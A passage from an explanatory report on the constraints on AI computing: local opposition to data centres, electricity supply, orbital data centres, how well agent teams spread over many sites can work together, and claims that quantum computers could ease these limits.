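Data centres also need the consent of nearby residents, and in the US they are losing it. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

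Some of these complaints are better founded than others. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed gas turbines. The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres often rose by less than the national average, because a grid can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

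Opposition gives developers a reason to split a project between several sites, since one lost vote then doesn't stop the whole project, but using more sites also means more votes to win. Companies could also move to empty land, but they have hardly done so so far. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

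### China has the power but not the chips

Electricity is more plentiful in China. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem", Fortune (2025) reported. China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power that year, while the US added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. Wind and solar plants run below full output most of the time, but if the new ones average 15% to 20% of their capacity, they will generate 65 to 87 gigawatts, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

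Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cheap, plentiful power lets a Chinese developer use chips that need more energy per operation, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Electricity therefore mainly limits developers in the US and other countries that can buy as many advanced chips as they can power.

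### Data centres in orbit

Data centres on satellites would avoid grid-connection queues and local votes. Google's Suncatcher project, described in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals et al., 2025), would put TPU chips in an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night. The satellites would be in sunlight almost constantly, so a solar panel could collect up to eight times as much energy per year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes.

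Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover 29 square kilometres to supply 10 gigawatts. The heat from the chips can leave only as radiation, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A surface radiates

*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

where *P* is the power in watts, *ε* the surface's emissivity (1 for a perfect radiator), *σ* = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ a physical constant, *A* the area in square metres and *T* the temperature in kelvin. At 60°C and an emissivity of 0.9, a flat panel radiating from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre. Ten gigawatts would take 8 square kilometres, or somewhat more because the sun and the Earth also warm the radiators. Cooling therefore doesn't rule out the idea, and the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels.

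Launch cost is a much bigger obstacle. Google's researchers estimate that if the price falls to $200 per kilogram, which they think possible by the mid-2030s, launching a satellite would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power. At $3,600 per kilogram, it would cost $14,700. Electricity for data centres on Earth costs $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt. The launch estimates assume satellites like SpaceX's Starlink, with a mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt and a life of five years. Satellites supplying ten gigawatts would weigh 200,000 tonnes and cost $40 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, or over $700 billion at $3,600. Starlink satellites don't carry racks of AI chips, so a real system would probably be heavier.

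Suncatcher's satellites would fly 100 to 200 metres apart and communicate by laser. In the laboratory, one such link carried 800 gigabits per second in each direction. But the proposed cluster has only 81 satellites, and if each had the 28 kilowatts of a current Starlink, together they would have about a 700th of the power of Colossus 2. A frontier training run would need hundreds of clusters, and the long-distance links and delays between them would be at least as bad as those between separate sites on Earth. Broken chips would also be hard to replace. This hardware would be better suited to running separate copies of a finished model than to one large training run.

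In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. When the company took over xAI in February, Elon Musk wrote that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. This would require satellites with half the mass per kilowatt of Starlink's, and hundreds of times as much cargo as all the world's rockets now carry in a year. Google plans to launch two prototype data-centre satellites by early 2027. Orbital data centres are unlikely to provide one gigawatt by 2030.

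### How much there could be by 2030

Forecasters roughly agree about how much power AI uses now. According to Our World in Data, AI data centres use about as much electricity as all other data centres in the IEA's scenario for 2030. AI's share is around 475 to 500 terawatt-hours, an average of 54 to 57 gigawatts. The IEA expects AI data centres' use to triple from 2025 to 2030, which implies about 18 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch's figure is 30 gigawatts of capacity, and sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity, which gives 18 to 24 gigawatts.

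Forecasts of growth differ. At the same rate of use, the IEA's figure for 2030 corresponds to about 70 to 95 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide, while Ostrovsky thinks the US alone could need 100 and will probably manage to supply it. The National Center for Energy Analytics gives a similar figure of 75 to 100 gigawatts of new US generation, mostly from gas. Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing.

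Which forecast is closer will depend mostly on how soon manufacturers can deliver more turbines and transformers, and on whether grid operators let data centres connect early if they agree to use less power at peak times. Even if only half of the 76 gigawatts that Norris and colleagues found at the strictest limit were usable, that would exceed the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025.

A single training run needs much less. Ostrovsky expects the largest to require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. That would be between a tenth and a seventh of the world's AI capacity, even on the IEA's forecast. A leading developer could plausibly secure that much, but might have to take it in portions of a few hundred megawatts, wherever the grid has spare capacity.

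## Can a system spread over many sites act as one?

A developer who can get only a few hundred megawatts of power at each site will end up with chips in many cities. Once a model is trained, the developer could run one copy of it across several sites, so that every token depends on all of them. Each site could instead run its own copies of the model, which send each other messages. Or the sites could host a team of different models.

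The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes several forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*).

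Running one model across several sites would make sense if the best model were too large for any single site. Its builders would accept lower speed in the hope of higher quality. Copies at separate sites could each run at full speed, and together they might amount to a collective superintelligence. A team of different models might too, and they would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Epoch AI's example model, with 72 trillion parameters, fits in two or three racks, so how much many copies can do together matters more than whether one model can span several sites.

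### Light delay and the size of a mind

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out how large a thinking machine can be before signal delays become a problem, using the brain as a reference. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres per second, so they cross 0.1 metres of brain in about 1 millisecond. The table compares this delay with the delay in fibre and with the time a model takes to write. The speed of 50 tokens per second is an assumption from *Avalon-M1*, a study of AI teams by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026). The speed of 1,400 tokens per second is the most the example model could write for one user in one building.

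| Distance | One-way delay in fibre | Compared with a signal across the brain | Tokens written meanwhile at 50 per second | At 1,400 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | half as long | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 5 times as long | 0.25 | 7 |
| 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference | 100 ms | 100 times as long | 5 | 140 |

Some signals in the brain are much slower. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives delays of a few milliseconds up to 100, so the slowest are about as long as the delay to the other side of the world. But neurons are slow too, and a long delay does less harm to a system that takes a long time over each step. Sandberg's paper captures this in a ratio:

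*S* = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The cycle time is the time one basic processing step takes, so *S* is the number of steps a part could complete while waiting for a signal from the far end. With a cycle time of 1 millisecond, the brain's *S* is about 1. The example model, if it has 100 layers, takes about 7 microseconds per layer. If it were spread over 1,000 kilometres, its *S* would be about 700.

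The faster a system's parts run, the smaller it must be to act as one. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and calculates that a similar mind could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it, if its signals travelled at the full speed of light. Signals travel more slowly in fibre, which reduces the limit to about 20,000 kilometres, so a mind that thought at human speed could just about span the Earth. One that thought a thousand times faster would have to fit within 20 kilometres.

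A system can be larger than this if it is made of partly independent parts. The brain works this way to some extent. Its fast low-level systems handle much of perception and movement on their own, and slower systems step in when needed, yet people still experience their minds as unified. Sandberg conjectured that a much larger mind could have more such levels, each coordinating over longer times than the one below. One of his imagined designs, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius. Its switches take a picosecond, so a part with *S* = 1 could be only 0.3 millimetres across. For the whole sphere, *S* would be about 40 billion, and Sandberg treats each part as a "semi-independent unit".

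Better engineering can't remove the limit on size, because it follows from the speed of light. Sandberg's idea that a mind could stay unified through many more levels is only an extrapolation from the brain. Because of the delay, distant parts must do most of their work without communicating with each other, as separate copies of a model already do. This doesn't show that their goals would diverge.

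### What the sites would have to exchange

The largest team of agents that a company has described in detail worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the team of about 10,000 agents proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without bound. The work took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

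All of that text comes to 520 gigabytes, at about 4 bytes per token. Averaged over 88 hours, that is 13 megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection could upload. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each sent a message about every 20 minutes. A round trip to the other side of the world takes 0.2 seconds, so distance would hardly have slowed them.

Sharing a model's internal numbers means sending far more data. The figures in the table are for the example model, with 16,384 numbers per token, and a single pair of fibres carrying 5 terabytes per second.

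| What the sites send | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| All the text of the Navier–Stokes run | 0.5 terabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Activations for the same tokens, crossing between two sites once | 4,300 terabytes | 14 minutes |
| One set of gradients, at 16 bits per parameter | 144 terabytes | 29 seconds |
| One new set of weights, at 4 bits per parameter | 36 terabytes | 7 seconds |

Fourteen minutes is nothing in a run of 88 hours, so the main obstacle to splitting a model is still delay.

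Text leaves out most of what happened inside the model that wrote it. The activations for one token take up 8,000 times as much space as the token itself, though nobody knows how much of that information would help another agent. Unlike people or mixed teams of models, identical copies of a model can send each other their key-value caches, usually within a few milliseconds, so one copy can continue exactly where another stopped.

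### Learning from many sites at once

Copies can also pool what they learn. In reinforcement learning, one site can update the model while the others only run it. The other sites generate attempts at tasks, score them and send back the text, the scores and the probability the model gave each token. At 10 bytes per token, a billion tokens of attempts come to 10 gigabytes. The training site then adjusts the weights and sends out the new version.

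For the example model, sending 36 terabytes to a site every ten minutes takes 60 gigabytes per second, about an eightieth of what one pair of fibres can carry. Epoch AI's links for synchronous pretraining would have 12,000 times that capacity. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using computers around the world to write the attempts. DiLoCo also exchanges updates rarely, but every site trains the model.

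The main drawback is that the attempts come from older versions of the model. The software can partly correct for this by weighting each token by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 would count 1.5 times. The correction becomes unreliable as the versions differ more, which is a greater problem on long tasks. Some attempts in Zarov and colleagues' experiments lasted over five hours, long enough for a model updated every ten minutes to change about 30 times. A single campus would have the same problem if it kept updating the model during long attempts, so distance adds little to the problem.

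### Work that agents can't divide

A team can't finish sooner than the part of its work that has to happen in order. If agents can divide a fraction *p* of a task among themselves, Amdahl's law gives the greatest speed-up from *N* agents:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a project would take one agent 1,000 hours and 5% of the work must be done in sequence. Ten agents would need at least 50 + 95 = 145 hours, a hundred would need 59.5, and ten thousand would need 50.1. The speed-up can never exceed a factor of 20. Beyond a hundred agents, the developer would gain much more from a faster model than from more copies.

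Amdahl's law applies to one fixed project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which applies when a larger machine takes on more work in the same time. Ten thousand agents could complete ten thousand separate projects in 1,000 hours, but none of the projects would be harder than one agent could manage.

Real teams of language models speed up less than Amdahl's limit allows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of different sizes and found almost no speedup on highly sequential tasks. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speedup fell significantly short of the limit.

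Zarov and colleagues measured how much of a team's output lay on its critical path, the longest chain of work in which each step waits for the previous one. In teams of up to nine agents, the share was 26% to 50% on 11 of 12 benchmarks. If the agents evenly divided the work that could be done in parallel, then 17% to 44% of the total was sequential, and adding more agents could make the team at most about 2 to 6 times as fast as one agent doing all the work. Some of the sequential work is coordination, which a better-organised team might reduce.

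### Which tasks benefit from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and the same computing budget for each. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63, a gain of 81%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could craft an item in three short steps, but a team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

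On average across all the tasks, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference. Teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Coordination overhead ranged from 58% for agents that exchanged no messages to 515% for teams that combined a coordinator with discussion between members. The models dated from 2025 and had no special training for teamwork.

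In November 2026, Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of copies. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. The copies share files and a message board, and training rewards the whole team for the result. The team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. To see how much of this gain came from teamwork, the researchers also ran a single agent until it had written as many tokens as the team, and had eight agents work separately before another copy chose the best answer.

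| Task | One agent | Team of up to eight hires | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding information | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Where the team did better than a single agent, giving that agent as many tokens as the team recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents came within a point of the team on average. The team's clearest advantage was speed. Assuming fixed writing speeds, the researchers estimate that it finished about three times as fast as the single agent with equal tokens and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents.

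Training seems to matter a great deal. Two other models, which had not learned to use this kind of team, scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they worked in one. The teams also became more hierarchical during training. On software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%. Leads spent 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as each other's.

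### How large a team can usefully be

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tried larger numbers of agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and writing fast code for GPUs. A program scored every attempt, so a group's result was the best that any member achieved. The researchers used 100 agents as individuals, as ten teams of ten or, on four of the tasks, as a single team. The ten teams beat the individuals on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single team on all four tasks where it was used, by 8% to 30%. On each of those four tasks, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.

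A simple formula for the expected best result explains much of this:

best ≈ *μ* + *σ* × *a*

Here *μ* is the average score of one attempt, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *a* grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.54 for ten to 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, individuals averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. One big team makes only one attempt, so its expected score is its average. The formula assumes a bell-shaped spread of scores, and it correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

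In these experiments, teams of equals did better than teams in which a manager assigned the work. This seems to conflict with the hierarchies in Zarov and colleagues' teams. The reason may be that the model had not been trained to manage, but nobody has tested this.

Adding agents also helps with some jobs more than others. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a mixed team in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads 2 to 16 workers running on a cheaper model, Luna. Going from two planning workers to sixteen raised the gain over a single agent from 3.2% to 7.1%. Using more than four workers to write or check code brought no further gain. With sixteen planners, the mixed team came within 1.4 points of a team that used only GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost 70% less.

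Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, because total token use rose with every agent added, and the comparison of team sizes measured token use rather than the quality of the applications.

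The Navier–Stokes run used far more agents than any of these experiments. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, and its researchers used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The run was therefore closer to many parallel teams than to one crowd. It resembles Sandberg's hierarchy, in which the parts work mostly alone and exchange results more slowly.

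It isn't clear how many of the agents were necessary. The group had a head start from a related result about the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents had reached in about 50 hours, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Anthropic says that a research version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis in two sessions, using 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 as many as the group used. The problems differ too much to compare the methods, but a new mathematical result doesn't always require many agents.

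### Greater intelligence or only more output

The best evidence that a team can do more than its members comes from tasks on which individuals stop improving. When Wang and colleagues asked agents to formalise a difficult theorem, the best of 100 individuals scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. On the machine-learning task, giving one agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and gained 5.4 points. If teams keep finding what lone agents miss, a large enough organisation of copies could solve problems that no copy would solve alone, much as research communities do.

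However, one copy could do everything a team of identical copies does, and give the same answers, by taking each role in turn and reading the same messages. It would just take longer. On this view, a network of copies adds speed, and any gain in ability comes from how the work is organised. The added speed still matters a great deal in practice. One copy writing 50 tokens per second would need 82 years to write the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run.

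Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *N* answers is worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent answers, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team has such a ceiling, and suggests testing whether different models would raise it. A ceiling on averaging matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

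An experiment could separate the two views by testing the same model on problems that single agents rarely solve, in three arrangements: one agent in a single long session, many agents working separately, and an organised team. Each arrangement would get the same total number of tokens, and the researchers would raise that total step by step. If the lone agent and the separate agents eventually caught up with the team, teamwork would be adding only speed. It would be adding ability if their results levelled off while the team's kept rising. To count as a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, the team would have to pull far ahead in many fields, including those where no program can score the answers.

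## The view that quantum computers would change the constraints

All the limits described so far apply to ordinary chips, and some physicists expect quantum computers to ease several of them. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) hope for cheaper training, smaller memories, less traffic between data centres and lower energy use. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have a stake in the outcome.

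Spiropulu and Neven's case starts from how much a few qubits can represent. Describing the state of 40 qubits takes 2⁴⁰ numbers, about 1.1 trillion, which is roughly how many parameters MAI-Thinking-1 has. A single quantum operation can change all of the numbers describing the state. Spiropulu and Neven accept that far fewer bits can go into the machine or come out of it, so the advantage depends on finding algorithms that do useful work with numbers nobody can read directly. They count at least seventy algorithms with some quantum advantage. A critic, amithagar, in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, counts only three broad classes of problem with a proven, substantial advantage: factoring, simulating quantum systems and searching.

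Spiropulu and Neven also argue that physics determines what any machine can do, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations available. They expect this to happen by AI's centenary in the 2050s. The argument is too general to show how much quantum computers would help, because it would hold even if quantum operations were useful for only a few rare tasks.

### Grover's search

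Suppose a program can check whether an answer is right but can't narrow the search. With *N* possible answers, an ordinary computer has to try half of them on average. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm needs about √*N* checks.

The algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all the possible answers. Each answer has an amplitude, the number whose square gives its probability. With four answers, each amplitude is 0.5 and each probability is 0.25. The algorithm then repeats two operations. The first, the check, flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude. The second reflects every amplitude about the average, so the right answer's amplitude ends up as far above the average as it was below.

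| Stage | Each of the three wrong answers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the check | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After reflecting about the average, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

With four possible answers, a single check is enough. With a larger number, *N*, each answer's amplitude starts at 1/√*N*, and each early round adds about 2/√*N* to the right answer's amplitude. That amplitude gets close to 1 after about 0.79 × √*N* rounds, which is 785 for a million answers. An ordinary computer would need 500,000 checks on average. The number of rounds grows with the square root of *N* because the algorithm builds up an amplitude, and the chance of success is the amplitude squared.

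No quantum algorithm can search substantially faster than Grover's without some further clue about the answer. That speed-up is far too small to make blind search a practical way to train a model. A model with 1 trillion parameters of 4 bits each has 2 to the power of 4 trillion possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need roughly the square root of that number of steps, which is still 2 to the power of 2 trillion. Ordinary training avoids blind search by following the gradient. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using Grover's algorithm to search data and detect rare events, and note that the speed-up appears only in long computations.

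### The HHL algorithm

Many tasks in statistics reduce to solving *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known matrix, *b* is a known list of numbers and *x* is a list of *N* unknowns. In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published an algorithm, now called HHL, that can do this in time that grows with a power of log *N*. An ordinary computer needs *N* steps just to write down the solution.

In the simplest case, a matrix stretches certain directions without turning them. If *A* doubles lengths along one direction and halves them along another, solving *Ax* = *b* means halving the part of *b* along the first direction and doubling the part along the second. HHL stores *b* in the amplitudes of a quantum state, splits it into these directions, works out each stretch factor and divides by it. This leaves a state with amplitudes proportional to *x*.

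The speed-up requires a fast way to load *b* and to look up entries of *A* in superposition. The original algorithm also requires a sparse matrix, one with few non-zero entries in each row. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest, must be small because the running time grows with it. Finally, the user must want only a summary of *x*, such as how closely it matches another list. Each measurement gives just one position in *x*, so reading out all of *x* would take at least about *N* runs and cancel the speed-up.

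Classical algorithms have already removed part of quantum computers' apparent advantage on dense matrices. In 2017 Kerenidis and Prakash proposed a quantum recommendation system that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. Tang then found a classical algorithm whose running time also doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the data, provided that it can look up and sample entries in a comparable way. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) settled how large a gap remains in the worst case. The gap depends on *ρ*, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At a fixed condition number and accuracy, the quantum algorithm needs about *ρ* look-ups and the best classical one needs about *ρ*⁴. They proved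 that no classical algorithm can do much better, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. If *ρ* is 1,000, the quantum algorithm needs about a thousand look-ups and the classical one about a trillion.

A gap this large could matter in practice, because estimates cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that quadratic speed-ups like Grover's won't be useful on early machines, while fourth-power ones are much more promising. But Chakrabarti and colleagues don't count the steps needed to load the matrix. Their hardest matrices have about *ρ*⁴ entries, so loading one takes about a trillion steps when *ρ* is 1,000. A quantum computer would be faster overall only if it used the same stored matrix many times, and the matrix would have to be stored in a QRAM, which nobody has built at scale.

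### Quantum oracle sketching

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa, Neven and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, quantum oracle sketching, that does without the store. It reads ordinary data one sample at a time, uses each sample to adjust the quantum state slightly, and then discards the sample.

Suppose a data set holds 1,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A quantum algorithm needs an operation, called an oracle, that flips the sign of every positive review's amplitude at once, much as Grover's check does for the right answer. Flipping the sign is the same as rotating the amplitude by 180 degrees. The machine can approximate this using 100,000 random samples from the reviews, by rotating a positive review's amplitude by 1.8 degrees each time that review comes up. Each review comes up about 100 times, so the rotations add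 up to roughly 180 degrees. In general, with *N* items and *M* samples, each rotation is 180 × *N*/*M* degrees.

Some reviews come up more often than others, which leaves an error. For random rotations in general, the error would be about *N*²/*M*, and the machine would need so many samples that its advantage would disappear. Here each rotation affects only one review's amplitude, which keeps the error to about *N*/*M*. An algorithm that uses the oracle *Q* times needs fresh samples each time, and each use must also be *Q* times as accurate. For a total error of *ε*, the number of samples is therefore about

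*M* = *N* × *Q*² / *ε*

The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of uses, so ten uses take a hundred times as many samples as one. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this quadratic growth. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) points out that correlated data further multiplies the number of samples needed by what Zhao and colleagues call the repetition number. If every sample arrives ten times, the machine needs ten times as many samples.

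With the oracle, the machine can run an HHL-type algorithm that stores the solution in amplitudes. To read it out, Zhao and colleagues use classical shadows, a technique that measures many copies of a state in random ways and keeps a short record of the results. They adapted the technique to preserve plus and minus signs, because the sign determines which class an item belongs to. An ordinary computer can then use the record to classify any new item with few non-zero features, without recovering the full list of weights, which would be too long to read.

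### What the theorem says

Zhao and colleagues consider three tasks: solving linear systems, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and dimension reduction, which summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most. They prove that a quantum machine whose size grows only with a power of log *N* can succeed with about *N* samples, while a classical machine of size *N*⁰·⁹⁹ cannot. For a trillion items, log₂ *N* is 40 and *N*⁰·⁹⁹ is about 760 billion, so the classical machine would need almost enough memory to store the whole dataset. If the data's statistics change over time, a classical machine without enough memory would need more samples than any fixed power of *N*.

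The proof measures how much a small memory can carry forward. Zhao and colleagues construct data in which each useful fact is spread over separate blocks of about *N* samples, so a machine has to remember part of one block while it reads the next. A classical machine with *S* bits of memory that reads *M* samples can carry at most about *S* × *M*/*N* bits from block to block. If a classical algorithm needs *Q*c look-ups to solve the problem, this total must be at least *Q*c. With the number of samples that the quantum machine uses, the classical machine needs a memory of at least about

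*S* = *Q*c / *Q*²

Grover's search gives no memory advantage by this formula, because *Q*c is about *N* and *Q* is about √*N*, and the two cancel. A memory advantage requires a more than quadratic quantum speedup. Zhao and colleagues use a problem called Forrelation, which a quantum computer can solve with a fixed number of look-ups, while a classical one needs nearly *N*.

This result is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard, and it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time. But the proof of the classical limit uses specially constructed data, and a real dataset could be much easier to compress.

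### Tests on film reviews and cells

Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the methods on real data, including film reviews from IMDb and measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026), which extends the method to networks, reports that this was about a millionth of the memory needed by methods that store the whole dataset, and a ten-thousandth of that needed by the classical streaming methods tested.

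No quantum computer took part, and nobody simulated the full quantum circuits, which would be too large. The theory guarantees that the quantum method reaches the exact solution given enough samples, so Zhao and colleagues computed that solution on ordinary computers and worked out how many qubits the method would need. For classifying one item, their formula is

qubits = 2 × log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 3

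with each logarithm rounded up. *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of features of each item, and *s* is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data. Suppose there are 200,000 reviews and 400,000 different words, none of which appears in more than 10,000 reviews. The formula gives 57 qubits, and doubling everything adds only three. A simple classical streaming method keeps one weight per word, or 400,000 numbers.

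Those 400,000 numbers take up 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Even a million numbers per qubit would take up only about 240 megabytes, which fits in a phone. So at the sizes tested, the saving is very little memory, even though the ratio is large. It would matter in practice only for much larger datasets, which also take much longer to read.

The classical competitors were general-purpose methods. Zhao and colleagues tried newer ones that track the most informative features. These raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes and still needed far more memory than the quantum method. The researchers left comparison with methods tuned to each dataset for later work.

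### Criticisms and replies

Zhao writes in *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* (Quantum Frontiers) that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would take a universe-sized dataset and a matching amount of time. Reading 10⁸⁰ samples, about one per atom, at a billion a second would take 3 × 10⁶³ years.

amithagar's main criticism is that the paper describes what one could do with an instrument that doesn't exist. Zhao expects machines of the required size in the near future, while amithagar expects them to take decades. amithagar also objects to a passage that extrapolates to larger machines while "ignoring the exponential runtime overhead". The revised paper instead gives the running time as about *N*. Both descriptions are correct, because *N* grows exponentially with the number of qubits, but the new wording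 shows more clearly that the time is roughly proportional to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory would take about as long by their estimates, and might be faster in practice because its basic operations are quicker. They suggest that quantum computers could perform many of the rotations in parallel.

Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, points out that the quantum state has to survive until the last sample arrives, and that the machine has to accept new data in the middle of a calculation, which current quantum computers generally can't do. Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which an ordinary computer collects the samples and prepares the circuit beforehand. When matching related DNA sequences, this version found the right family 99% of the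 time with 8,192 samples, about half the number of pieces of sequence in the data.

The circuits were very large, though. For a smaller dataset that fitted on nine qubits, 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit gates, or 1,000 per sample, because the machine has to pick out one of 512 items before rotating it. Merging repeated samples cut the total to about 400,000, and a better compiler could probably reduce it much further. But an offline version has to store the samples' combined effect and the circuit in ordinary memory, so it loses the guaranteed memory advantage.

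The demands also grow quickly with the data. For a billion items, 100 uses of the oracle and a total error of 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring constant factors. At one microsecond per sample, that would take about three years. *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) calculates that the error rate per gate must stay below about *ε*²/(*NQ*²), which in this example is one error in 10¹⁵ gates. The paper also criticises how Zhao and colleagues arrived at 60 qubits.

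The method also doesn't train language models. Zhao says that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility for modern generative AI", and compares the field today to machine learning before neural networks took over. The comparison reflects a hope about what people will discover once they can experiment on large quantum computers, and the theorem neither supports nor contradicts that hope.

### Quantum links between data centres

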